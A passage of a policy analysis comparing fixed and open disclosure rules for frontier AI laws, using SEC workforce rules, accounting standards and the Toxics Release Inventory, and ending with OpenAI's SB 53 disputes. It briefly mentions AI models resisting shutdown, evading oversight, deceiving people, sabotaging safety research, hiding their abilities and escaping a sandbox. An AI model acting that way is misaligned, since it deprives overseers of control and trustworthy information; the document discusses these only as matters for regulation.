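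| Two a year, and an out-of-date template does $2 million of harm a year | (6 + 2 − 1) / 0.2 | 35 |
| Two a year, and lenient readings of the standard do $100,000 of harm per report | (6 − 1) / (0.2 + 0.1) | about 17 |
| Two a year, with both harms | (6 + 2 − 1) / (0.2 + 0.1) | about 23 |

Revision frequency changes the answer more than any other factor in the table. Current bills suggest that revisions would happen less than twice a year. The House bill on foundation models would have the FTC revisit its disclosure rules annually, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*. PolicyRisk's summary of the FRONTIER Act describes reviews of the act's coverage thresholds at least every two years. A review may not lead to a revision, so the real cost could be even lower.

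The number of reports will be small, since the FRONTIER Act focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Representative Scott Franklin (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). If five companies each publish three reports a year, the standard costs $2 million less than the template when the template needs two revisions a year, but $1 million more when the template needs only one.

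That count leaves out the work readers do to interpret each disclosure. Suppose officials and researchers together spend an extra $300,000 interpreting each report written under the standard. The template then saves $500,000 per report, and break-even falls from 25 reports to 10. But the template saves reading time only for the people it suits. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need from AI transparency, concludes that documentation standards serve particular groups and contexts and are not a universal solution.

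The two harms in the table support different choices. When a template becomes outdated, companies report on tests that no longer matter and may omit the ones that do, which is a reason to use the standard. The template is better at preventing the other harm, in which companies read the standard leniently and publish less than the drafter intended. The harm from lenient readings grows with every report, so it matters more as the industry gets larger.

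The break-even figure of 2.5 reports applies only when a subject needs revision just once every two years. If tests change twice a year but the agency is slow to revise the template, the template will be out of date most of the time. If that delay caused $4.5 million of harm a year, break-even would return to 25 reports. The calculation should therefore include the time agencies take to make rules.

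For the most serious risks, both kinds of harm could far exceed the administrative costs. SB 53 treats property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. An extra one-in-a-thousand chance of such an event each year costs $1 million on average, which moves the break-even point by five reports. Nobody has good estimates of how a disclosure rule changes those odds. The calculation still helps a drafter see which assumption the decision depends on, and it may settle the matter for paperwork items with little safety significance.

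### What Schuett and colleagues recommend

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. They place requirements on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a prescribed testing protocol. Four questions set the most specific wording that a requirement can bear:

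- How well do experts understand the risks? Specific rules for poorly understood risks tend to miss them or impose needless burdens.
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce those risks? If not, a principle is usually better.
- How important is legal certainty? The more it matters, the stronger the case for a rule, although companies can find a long technical list harder to follow than a simple principle.
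- How well do companies' incentives match the public's? A poor match calls for specific wording or for close oversight of how companies interpret a principle.

Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details depends on another four questions: what expertise each body has, how often the text will need updating, what incentives each body has, and whether someone above it can supervise its work.

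Schuett and colleagues then applied their framework to nine safety practices that the UK government described in 2023. They call the framework coarse and say they are quite uncertain about exactly where each practice belongs in it.

| Practice | How specific | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policies (safeguards tied to what a model can do) | Rather abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
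| Model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Rather abstract | No best practices yet |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Quite specific | The categories of information are relatively clear |
| Security, including for model weights | In between | Experts can draft guidelines, but AI-specific attacks are uncertain |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Relatively specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Bug bounty programs offer norms to copy |
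| Identifiers for AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Little agreement on priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will change |
| Controls and audits of training data | Quite abstract | The range of risks in a dataset is unclear |

Most of the nine are things developers do to make models safer, and most should be required in fairly abstract terms. Reporting is the exception. Schuett and colleagues point out that model cards are already common, that governments know roughly what to ask for, and that companies have a reason to withhold information because they worry about their intellectual property. They think regulators could write the reporting requirements themselves. Their work supports open-ended safety duties much better than open-ended disclosure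 duties. People overlook this difference when they cite it in support of flexibility in general.

Reporting and testing overlap because developers report the results of tests. Schuett and colleagues would specify testing methods only in general terms, even in voluntary standards. One reason is that the best way to elicit a model's capabilities, using prompts, tools and further training, varies between models, and a model's developer usually knows most about it. A disclosure rule can allow for this by requiring developers to describe their elicitation techniques without prescribing which ones to use.

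Overall, they recommend that governments require developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers do so, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements should become more specific as best practices emerge. Regulation can also move in the opposite direction. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s onwards, but its regulators had started out with more expertise than the industry, whereas in AI the companies know more.

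California has so far adopted open requirements without much of the oversight that Schuett and colleagues proposed to go with them, so its policy differs from theirs. Its disclosure section gives no official the job of deciding whether a developer's approach is good enough.

### The seven assumptions in 2026

They base their advice on seven assumptions and say that relying more on rules might be better if any of them is wrong. The assumptions date from 2024, so a drafter should check whether they still hold.

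A. *Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.* This is still true of how likely each danger is, but much less true of what the dangers are. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill lists dangers including models that resist shutdown, stolen model weights and capabilities for attacking critical infrastructure. A legislature can require companies to report such events once it can list them.

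B. *Many safety practices are still new*, although publishing a safety framework no longer is. California's legislature called it an "industry best practice" among the major developers, in a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases. Testing is less settled. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the politics of measuring AI, proposes making companies disclose whether anyone has checked a benchmark for contamination, which occurs when its questions leak into a model's training data.

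Schuett and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to invent safety practices because they pay high salaries and have unrestricted access to their own models. These advantages still help developers invent better tests, but they hardly help them meet a filing deadline.

D. *Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.* According to the same Californian finding, not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". For safety practices, Schuett and colleagues were unsure whether this assumption supports principles or rules, since companies may exploit a principle's vagueness or a rule's loopholes. They counted it as a reason to make reporting requirements specific.

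E. *Regulators lack expertise and information.* Access to information is improving faster than expertise. California now receives confidential summaries about internal use, and the FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs access to the largest developers' unredacted materials. But the Institute for Security and Technology doubts whether CAISI can keep up with every release, which suggests that staffing is still a problem.

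F. *Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.* This is plausible, but California's law doesn't test it, because the disclosure section doesn't require anyone to judge companies' practices.

G. *Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.* The largest can afford the lawyers. One of the FRONTIER Act's thresholds is $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, according to PolicyRisk. Smaller companies may still count as frontier developers in California, though their duties there are mostly fixed items. Money doesn't protect a company against every kind of uncertainty. In June, for example, the administration made Anthropic suspend its best models.

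The leading federal bill partly contradicts the assumption about regulators' judgment. Schuett and colleagues expected requirements to become more specific as regulators gained experience, but the bill would have a new official write some of them in the first six months. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, as well as criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial" and a change to a framework is "material".

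That is probably the right order for "material" and "substantial". California leaves companies to decide which framework changes need a public justification, and an official doesn't need to know how to make a model safe to write a better rule for which changes count. Minimum requirements for frameworks are harder to specify. An official would be guessing if they tried to set the right danger thresholds in 180 days, but could meet that deadline by requiring every framework to state its thresholds and the evidence behind them.

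### Sorting the common disclosure items

Most requirements have a part that drafters can specify and a part that they should leave flexible, so it helps to separate the two before deciding how specific each should be.

| Item | Fix now | Leave open | Fix later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Deadline, and a core list of incidents | Incidents nobody has foreseen | |
| Training compute | The figure and its unit | | Detailed counting conventions |
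| Test results | The fields every report must contain | Which tests to run | Shared tests, if evaluators come to agree on them |
| Risk thresholds | A duty to state them and the planned response | The level of each threshold | |
| Internal use | The reporting schedule | | The contents of each report |

Incident deadlines are the easiest requirement to make specific. Setting a number of days requires no science, and under Diver's analysis the wording should be clear because companies can easily hide an incident. Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it, and would let them supplement the report as they learn more. This addresses the usual objection to short deadlines, that early reports are incomplete. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders. The list of incidents needs an open-ended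 final entry because the worst event may be one the drafters didn't anticipate.

Training compute is a single figure, and any company near the 10^26 threshold already has to estimate it to know whether the law applies. California doesn't require developers to include it in their transparency reports. Drafters could add that requirement now and allow confidential filing if companies show that publication would reveal trade secrets. The rules for counting compute are more likely to change, so they fit better in agency guidance than in a statute. For example, developers may disagree about whether to include compute used to generate training data with another model.

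Requirements for reporting test results need the most careful division into fixed and flexible parts. The tests will change, but reports can always state the danger tested for, the method, the result, and the result that would have stopped the release. *The Benchmark Ceiling* suggests other details that would help a reader judge how much a score means, including the difficulty of the questions, the date of the last substantive update, and whether models already score near the top. It calls mainly for disclosing procedures and validity checks, and not necessarily the questions. That is sensible, since a published question can end up in the next model's training data.

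Fixed fields will do little to help readers compare companies if each company fills them in with its own terms. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) recommends that system cards use specific fields and controlled vocabularies (agreed lists of terms) so that readers can combine and compare the entries. Drafters could start with a few terms that developers currently use loosely, such as "external evaluation", and leave room beside them for explanation.

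The law should leave the levels of risk thresholds open for now. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, developers' attempts to set them were at an early stage, and the FRONTIER Act's supporters still want outside experts to judge companies' practices case by case. A number in the statute would look more authoritative than the evidence justifies. The law can still require developers to state their thresholds, because a developer that has none can say so. Moran's bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have Commerce set capability thresholds by regulation, but those determine which developers must report incidents, not which models they may release. If a later law makes risk thresholds a condition of release, its drafters will have to set the levels.

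Requirements on internal use are the best candidate for being made specific later. Outsiders can't observe how a company uses an unreleased model, so the case for a specific requirement is strong, but officials have little experience of what to ask. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists, among the changes from its draft, more emphasis on gathering evidence in a way that accounts for internal deployment. A drafter elsewhere could require filings every three months from the start, using California's schedule but without its option for developers to set their own. After a year or two, officials could see which details were useful, such as how much autonomy the model had and whether it evaded oversight, and make them required headings. The statute should set a date for that step, since companies used to filing vague summaries will have reason to resist it.

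## What fixed and open disclosure rules have produced in other fields

Legislators who plan to start with an open requirement and tighten it later can learn from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. In August 2020, the SEC voted three to two to make companies describe their "human capital", roughly their workforce and how they manage it, in their annual reports, but let them decide most of the content. A more prescriptive rule was on the SEC's agenda from 2021 until the agency dropped it in 2025 without adopting it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's survey of the filings, *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (2026). Researchers therefore have five years of evidence on what companies write under an open rule.

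### The SEC's workforce rule

The SEC's human capital disclosure rule has one fixed item, the number of employees. A company must also describe any workforce measures or objectives it focuses on in running the business, if they are material to understanding the business. The SEC chose not to define "human capital" because the term "may evolve over time", according to Mondaq's *SEC to Require Human Capital Disclosure*. It also declined to require a count of full-time and part-time staff. In 2025, only 14% of the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, gave such a breakdown.

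The arguments over the rule were much like those over frontier AI. *Human Capital Disclosures* (Bourveau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) describes the comments the SEC received. The head of the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes voluntary reporting standards, warned that fixed items would "lock in the practice" and become a box-ticking exercise. Many investors replied that without fixed items, companies would disclose selectively and nobody could compare the results. The SEC kept the rule open, reasoning that companies and their ways of calculating workforce measures vary too much for prescribed metrics to be comparable anyway.

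*Human Capital Disclosure* (Batish, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the first 100 annual reports from companies worth at least $1 billion and found that their human capital disclosures were mostly boilerplate, with few figures. The typical disclosure had grown from 84 words to 782, according to a summary by the CHRO Association, a trade group for heads of human resources.

*Corporate Human Capital Disclosures* (Demers, Wang and Wu, 2022) analyzes the text of 3,668 companies' first filings. The median disclosure was 430 words long, and 16% of companies wrote fewer than 100. Numbers made up about 2.6% of the median text. Positive words outnumbered negative ones by nearly four to one, whereas the rest of the business description was slightly negative. The very short disclosures had proportionally more numbers than the longer ones, so length is a poor measure of how much information a disclosure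 contains.

Companies that filed later in the first year wrote more, sounded more positive, used fewer numbers and resembled each other more. Demers, Wang and Wu think later filers learned from earlier ones how to comply in appearance only. This is plausible, but each company appears in the data only once, so the trend is a difference between early and late filers, not a change within any company over time.

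Bourveau and colleagues followed companies over time, collecting by hand every workforce figure in 12,356 annual reports from 2,395 companies between 2018 and 2023. They also checked which figures were on the lists of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which recommends metrics it considers financially material for each of 77 industries.

| Share of companies whose annual report had | Before the rule | After the rule |
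|---|---|---|
| A "human capital" heading | Under 1% | Over 85% |
| At least one workforce figure | 40% | 72% |
| At least one figure that SASB recommends for the industry | 9% | 25% |
| Figures on diversity | Under 2% | 35% by 2023 |
| Figures on recruitment and turnover | Under 2% | 20% |

The share with at least one figure had been flat for three years and jumped as soon as the rule took effect, so the rule probably caused much of the increase. Bourveau and colleagues are more cautious about crediting the rule for increases on individual topics, since the pandemic and the protests of 2020 also drew attention to staffing and diversity. Some of the information was already being reported elsewhere: by 2023, nearly 40% of annual reports included figures that companies already had to give to other agencies, such as injury rates, up from almost none before the rule.

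The figures did not become more comparable. SASB recommended 219 workforce metrics across all sectors. Before the rule, 13 of them appeared in the reports of more than a quarter of the companies in the relevant sector, and afterwards 16 did. The overlap between the metrics reported by companies in the same industry, measured by an index, fell when the rule took effect and then stayed flat for three years. Anthropic's 2025 proposal relied on consensus best practices emerging from an open requirement, but companies under this rule did not converge even though they had a ready-made list of metrics.

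Investors seem to have used the figures selectively. *Regulated Human Capital Disclosures* (Rouen, Bourveau and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same project, measured how far share prices moved in the three days around each filing. After the rule, prices moved more when companies published workforce figures, but only in industries where the workforce was likely to matter financially, and only for metrics on SASB's list. There was no sign that investors reacted to the extra figures companies chose themselves. These results are correlations, and annual reports contain plenty of other news.

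The open text may be more informative than it looks. Haslag, Sensoy and White, in *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover*, compare what companies write about turnover with data on actual job moves. According to Demers, Wang and Wu, an early version of that study found that the disclosures tended to respond to real changes in the workforce.

### Why bad results stayed out

In theory, an open rule could by itself lead companies to disclose bad results, through a process economists call unravelling. The companies with the best results disclose them to stand out, and readers then assume that any company that stays silent did worse. The next-best companies disclose to avoid this suspicion, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

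Workplace injuries are a good test of the theory because companies also report them to the federal safety regulator. Bourveau and colleagues found that a company whose injury rate was one percentage point higher was 4.5 percentage points less likely to publish a safety figure in its annual report, but no less likely to publish figures on other topics. Their explanation is that companies with poor records can hide among those that leave out safety figures for other reasons, such as the cost of collecting data in many countries.

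They also interviewed 20 people from 16 of the 41 companies they approached. Interviewees at 15 companies said they used the rule's flexibility to present a positive story, and interviewees at 12 said they would not disclose information that made the company look bad. One asked, "Why would you air dirty laundry?" At half the companies, interviewees worried that publishing a figure once would commit them to publishing it every year. But ten said they were unsure what to disclose, so some omissions were probably innocent.

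Frontier developers can justify withholding results more easily than most companies can. The details of a test for bioweapons capability could help an attacker, and SB 53 lets developers redact text for security reasons. A developer can therefore give the same reason for omitting an alarming result as for omitting a reassuring one. There are so few frontier developers that readers will quickly notice a missing result, but they won't know why it is missing. Fixed disclosure items are most valuable for results like these because developers can't choose whether to report them.

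The SEC's own reason for an open rule, that it covers businesses as different as banks, mines and restaurants, is weaker for AI, because frontier developers all make the same kind of product and worry about a similar list of dangers. But the SEC's companies had established measures, such as staff turnover, that any company can calculate. AI developers lack such measures, and no comparable figure exists for how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

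### What changed when the politics did

Gibson Dunn has surveyed the S&P 100's filings every year since the SEC's rule began, sorting the disclosures into 28 topics. In 2025, 85% of the companies shortened their disclosures. The share giving statistics on gender fell from 59% to 28% in one year, and the share giving statistics on race or ethnicity fell from 55% to 26%. The SEC had not changed the rule, but companies cut back because diversity programs had become a legal and political risk. 81% still mentioned diversity or inclusion in some form.

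Frontier developers could do the same with a subject that became awkward, such as models evading their developers' control. SB 53's list of ten topics would stop them from dropping the subject, but they could still cut three pages of methods and results to one paragraph of principles. If the statute named the results that developers must report, they could not stop reporting one until the legislature repealed that requirement.

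The rule's openness also had benefits. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of S&P 100 companies describing support for employees' mental health rose from 35% to 54%, and the share describing flexible work rose from 19% to 32%, with no new rule. Companies also wrote about what mattered in their industry. Workplace safety appeared in 53% of all filings but only 15% of those from finance companies. Technology companies were twice as likely to give a turnover rate as S&P 100 companies overall.

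This is the trade-off between comparability and fit. A fixed template from 2020 would have made banks report on workplace safety and might have left out remote work. But fit doesn't explain every gap in what companies disclose. In 2025, 96% of S&P 100 companies wrote about attracting and retaining staff, which suggests that nearly all of them considered it material, but only 19% said how many people had left.

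SEC Chair Atkins thinks that fixed disclosure rules have gone too far. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he argues that burying shareholders in immaterial information protects nobody, and he has ordered a review of the whole regulation. *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which the SEC proposed in November, would make the rules on executive pay "more principles-based" and simplify the tables. No frontier AI law is nearly as detailed as the SEC's rules, but drafters risk adding a field after each new incident and never removing one, until the useful results are hard to find.

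### How accountants respond to precise standards

Accounting research contains the best-known evidence against precise rules. Leases show how the problem arises. For decades, one American test required a company to put a lease on its balance sheet if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could negotiate payments worth 89%, which met the standard exactly but defeated its purpose.

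Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which chief financial officers made reporting decisions under a more precise or a less precise standard. Officers applying the less precise standard were less inclined to choose the accounting treatment that flattered the company, and they agreed with each other more. A strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) restrained officers applying the more precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one.

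Kang and Lin (2011) got a similar result from 96 senior accounting students in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*. When the students had a motive to report aggressively, they were more likely to do so under rules-based standards, where they could aim at a numerical threshold. The students were making choices on paper, with no career or company to protect, so this study adds only a little support.

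In the experiments, an imprecise standard produced more agreement among finance chiefs, whereas the SEC's open rule produced little among companies. This is probably because the finance chiefs all had to answer the same question about the same case, and only the test for answering it was loose. Under the SEC's rule, each company also chose the question. That is a reason to fix the fields of a test report and leave the choice of tests open.

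Field evidence is less favourable to loose standards. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to describe cases in which they believed a client had tried to manipulate its reported profits, and the auditors recalled 515 attempts. Managers tended to structure transactions around precise standards, as with the 89% lease, and to manipulate without structuring transactions when standards were imprecise, for instance by stretching an estimate. Auditors were less likely to make managers correct the accounts for these kinds of manipulation.

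Critics of detailed rules often cite the first half of this finding. The full finding suggests that precision changes the method of manipulation, and that a company gets away with more when its method suits the standard. The data cover only the attempts that the auditors noticed.

The lesson about thresholds applies directly to frontier AI laws, which have several that a developer could stay just below, including those for compute and revenue. A developer could also split a large update into several small ones so that none counts as a substantial modification. Developers have much less reason to plan around a disclosure field that only records how much compute they used or what a test found, because no answer changes their duties. If the law later makes a test score a condition of release, that field becomes a threshold, and developers will have a reason to run the test in whatever way gives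 the lower score.

The finance chiefs' restraint under the loose standard is harder to transfer to AI. A chief financial officer who stretches a vague standard still has to persuade an auditor, and may have to defend the decision in court years later. Most frontier developers do not yet have an equivalent of the auditor. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, a later study, points out that earlier experiments looked only at people with short-term incentives. That limit may matter less for AI than for accounting, because developers racing to release a model have much the same incentives.

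### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory has very fixed disclosure rules. Under a 1986 federal law, industrial facilities report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed chemical they release. By 2010 the inventory covered 650 chemicals and almost 21,000 facilities, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. Because every facility reports in pounds, a resident can compare two local plants without knowing chemistry.

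Total reported releases were 30% lower in 2010 than in 2001, and reported air releases from industrial plants fell by 57% between 2007 and 2017, according to ENR's *EPA Data Says Industrial Toxin Release is Down*. These figures don't show how much pollution fell or whether publishing the data caused the decline.

The figures are companies' own estimates, so a facility can follow the template and still report wrong numbers. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the estimates with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings. The Society of Environmental Journalists cites an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity and NPR, which found that the estimates sometimes dramatically understate pollution. The data also leave out whole industries.

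Other policies also cut pollution over the same years. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) studied five of the most expensive air toxics rules the EPA issued between 1995 and 2000, and estimated that printing and publishing plants and pulp and paper mills made important cuts before the rules took effect. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of petroleum refineries, concludes that people have overestimated the effect of the inventory and underestimated that of conventional regulation. Electric utilities account for the largest part of the fall in air releases after 2007, and they were burning much less coal by 2017.

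The refinery study also suggests that if publication helped, it was most probably because state and local governments used the data to put pressure on plants. In that case, the inventory worked partly because its readers included officials with some power over the facilities.

Even a shared unit has limits. The EPA has added chemicals and industries since reporting began in 1987, so national totals from different years cover different things. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of printed circuit board makers between 1988 and 2003, notes that this hides some of the real decline. Metal mines handle so much material that a small change in the ore's composition can noticeably change the national total, according to the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry. A pound of one chemical can also do far more harm than a pound of another.

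AI developers have no common unit, like the pound, for reporting danger. If two developers each report that a model scored 40% on a test of virology knowledge, but each wrote its own test, the scores can't be compared. A template would still show who tested for what, by which method, and who left a field blank. That information is useful as long as nobody uses it to rank models by safety. Training compute comes closest to a common unit, but like the pound, it indicates little about harm, since it measures the size of an input.

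The EPA could also set up a monitor outside a facility's fence. Nobody outside an AI developer can monitor its internal use of unreleased models in this way, so a false report about that use would be harder to catch. With five companies instead of 21,000 facilities, an industry total would mostly reflect whichever developer was largest or counted most generously, so regulators should publish each developer's figures separately.

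### When each type worked

Fixed disclosure items worked well when companies could all measure the same thing in the same way and someone with power over those companies used the results. The toxics inventory roughly met both conditions. Its weak point was accuracy, which had to come from outside measurement because a template can't ensure it. Accounting shows that incentives matter too. A fixed figure is safer when a company's obligations don't change at a particular value.

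In AI, release dates and training compute fit these conditions reasonably well. Incident reports could fit them too, once the law defines an incident. Test results meet only some of the conditions, because developers don't yet use the same tests.

Open requirements worked well when the important subjects differed between companies or changed over time, and when disclosure didn't hurt the company. That is why companies began writing about mental health and flexible work without waiting for the SEC. Looser wording also worked well in the experiments, where everyone faced the same question. It worked badly wherever the honest answer was embarrassing. A safety framework mainly covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. These change quickly enough to need an open requirement, but they can also be embarrassing enough to make it fail.

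After three years of SEC filings, companies still had not agreed on metrics, and the SEC never issued the stricter rule that might have forced some agreement. A legislature that wants comparable test results from frontier developers will probably have to require common reporting headings from the start, while the details of the tests are still unsettled.

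## Wording an open requirement so that it can be enforced

Even a law that sets common reporting headings leaves a lot open, including which tests a developer runs and what counts as best practice. An open clause can still bind a company if a reader can tell what the company must do, what would be a breach and who could prove one. Current wordings differ widely on all three.

### Four open phrases compared

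| Wording | What a developer must do | What would be a breach | Who could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: describe how it "approaches" incorporating "industry-consensus best practices" | Publish a description and follow it | Having no description, or departing from it | The state Attorney General, from the company's own text |
| California and Illinois: "encouraged, but not required" to match best practice in transparency reports | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
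| FRONTIER Act: incorporate widely accepted approaches and meet minimum requirements | Adopt accepted methods and cover every minimum item | Omitting a minimum item, or perhaps an accepted method | The US Attorney General or participating state ones, helped by a yearly audit |
| EU Code of Practice: a "state-of-the-art" framework | Keep up with the best available methods | Relying on methods that better ones have overtaken | The European Commission, with expert evidence |

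The California clause requires a developer only to describe how it approaches incorporating best practice. A developer could write, "We review relevant standards every year and adopt those we judge useful." That would probably satisfy the clause, and a developer that then adopted nothing would be in breach only if it skipped the yearly review. An Attorney General could argue that "incorporating" implies adopting at least one practice. But the state would then have to identify a practice on which the industry agrees, and the section doesn't specify a list of such practices or a body that decides when consensus exists. In an industry this small, a single developer that disagrees could plausibly deny that there is a consensus.

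Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that Illinois copied California's wording on best practice, which is "encouraged, but not required." This phrase may make the disclosure requirement harder to enforce than if the law left it out. An Attorney General could otherwise argue that a "summary" of test results must be about as informative as the summaries that careful developers publish, but the phrase lets a company reply that legislators considered best practice and made it optional. To give the encouragement effect, drafters could require each developer to state whether its report matches best practice and which document it used for comparison. A false answer would then fall under the ban on misleading statements.

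The FRONTIER Act as introduced combines an open phrase with a list. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a framework must incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods and conform to minimum requirements that a Commerce official sets by rule. "Widely accepted" is not much clearer than "industry-consensus", though it doesn't require unanimity. More importantly, the bill drops the verb "approaches", so leaving out an accepted method could itself be a breach. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, so any company accused of that would dispute who has to accept a method before it counts as widely accepted. Enforcers would do better to start with the minimum requirements, since they can check a framework against a list.

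The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets the highest standard. Its glossary defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The standard can therefore rise without developers' agreement, for example when a university publishes a better test. The drawback is that a company may not learn that its methods have fallen behind until the Commission objects. Departing from the Code is not automatically illegal, because the legal duties are in the Act. The Act requires a developer that relies on neither the Code nor an official European standard to show that it complies by other adequate means. American drafters could likewise put the burden of explanation on the company.

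### Commitments that companies write for themselves

SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so its force depends mostly on what they choose to promise. If a developer promises in its framework that outsiders will test a model before release, the Attorney General can enforce that promise with only the framework, the release date and a record of what the developer did, without having to decide what good safety practice is. The Federal Trade Commission has policed privacy policies in much the same way for decades, treating a broken promise as a deceptive practice.

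The weakness is that a vaguer promise is harder to break. Here are three invented versions of one commitment, with what the state would have to prove in each case:

- "We will not release a model rated high-risk for cyberattacks until an outside team has tested its safeguards." The state needs two dates.
- "Before release, we apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." The state needs experts to testify that the safeguards were inappropriate, and the company will find experts who disagree.
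- "Our specialists consider a range of safeguards." The state has to show that they considered none.

Any of these would count as a description of how a developer approaches mitigation. The company that writes the first takes on the most legal risk and gains nothing for it under the statute. It can also switch to the third later, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development near certain danger levels by the summer of 2026. SB 53 did not prevent this, though commercial pressure could explain it as well as the law could.

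Under the California Legislature's text, SB 53's good-faith defence applies only to the ban on misleading statements, and the statement must also have been reasonable. The duty to comply with the framework is in another subdivision, which has no such defence. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore escape a charge of misleading the public and still be liable for not following the framework. Drafters should keep that separation, because if good faith also excused non-compliance, a company could answer almost any accusation by explaining how it had understood its own words.

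Redactions make breaches harder to find, because a watchdog can't report that a company broke a promise if the promise was blacked out. The duty to keep unredacted text for five years helps the state, but if the framework was vague from the start, there is no fuller version to demand. The section also has no procedure for challenging a redaction, so in practice the company decides first whether one is "necessary". Requiring developers to file the unredacted document with the state on the day they publish would at least let an official check the redactions.

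### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that a "high" rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

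OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

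To win a case, the state would first have to establish what the company's framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Ambiguity therefore helps the company that wrote the framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could adopt the same rule for frameworks in one sentence. If OpenAI narrowed its commitment when it used the safety report to clarify its framework, the change was arguably a material modification, which needs its own published justification.

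The state would also need evidence that may not exist. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In an enforcement case, the state normally has to prove that a model has the property that triggers a safeguard, and it will lose if nobody can measure that property. A better law would require each developer to state in its framework what it will do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

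The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December it had not announced any finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Johnston said a company has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

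The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so. Anyone can check whether a document is on a website, so this kind of claim is much easier to test than the one in the February dispute, which depends on one phrase and an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure directly.

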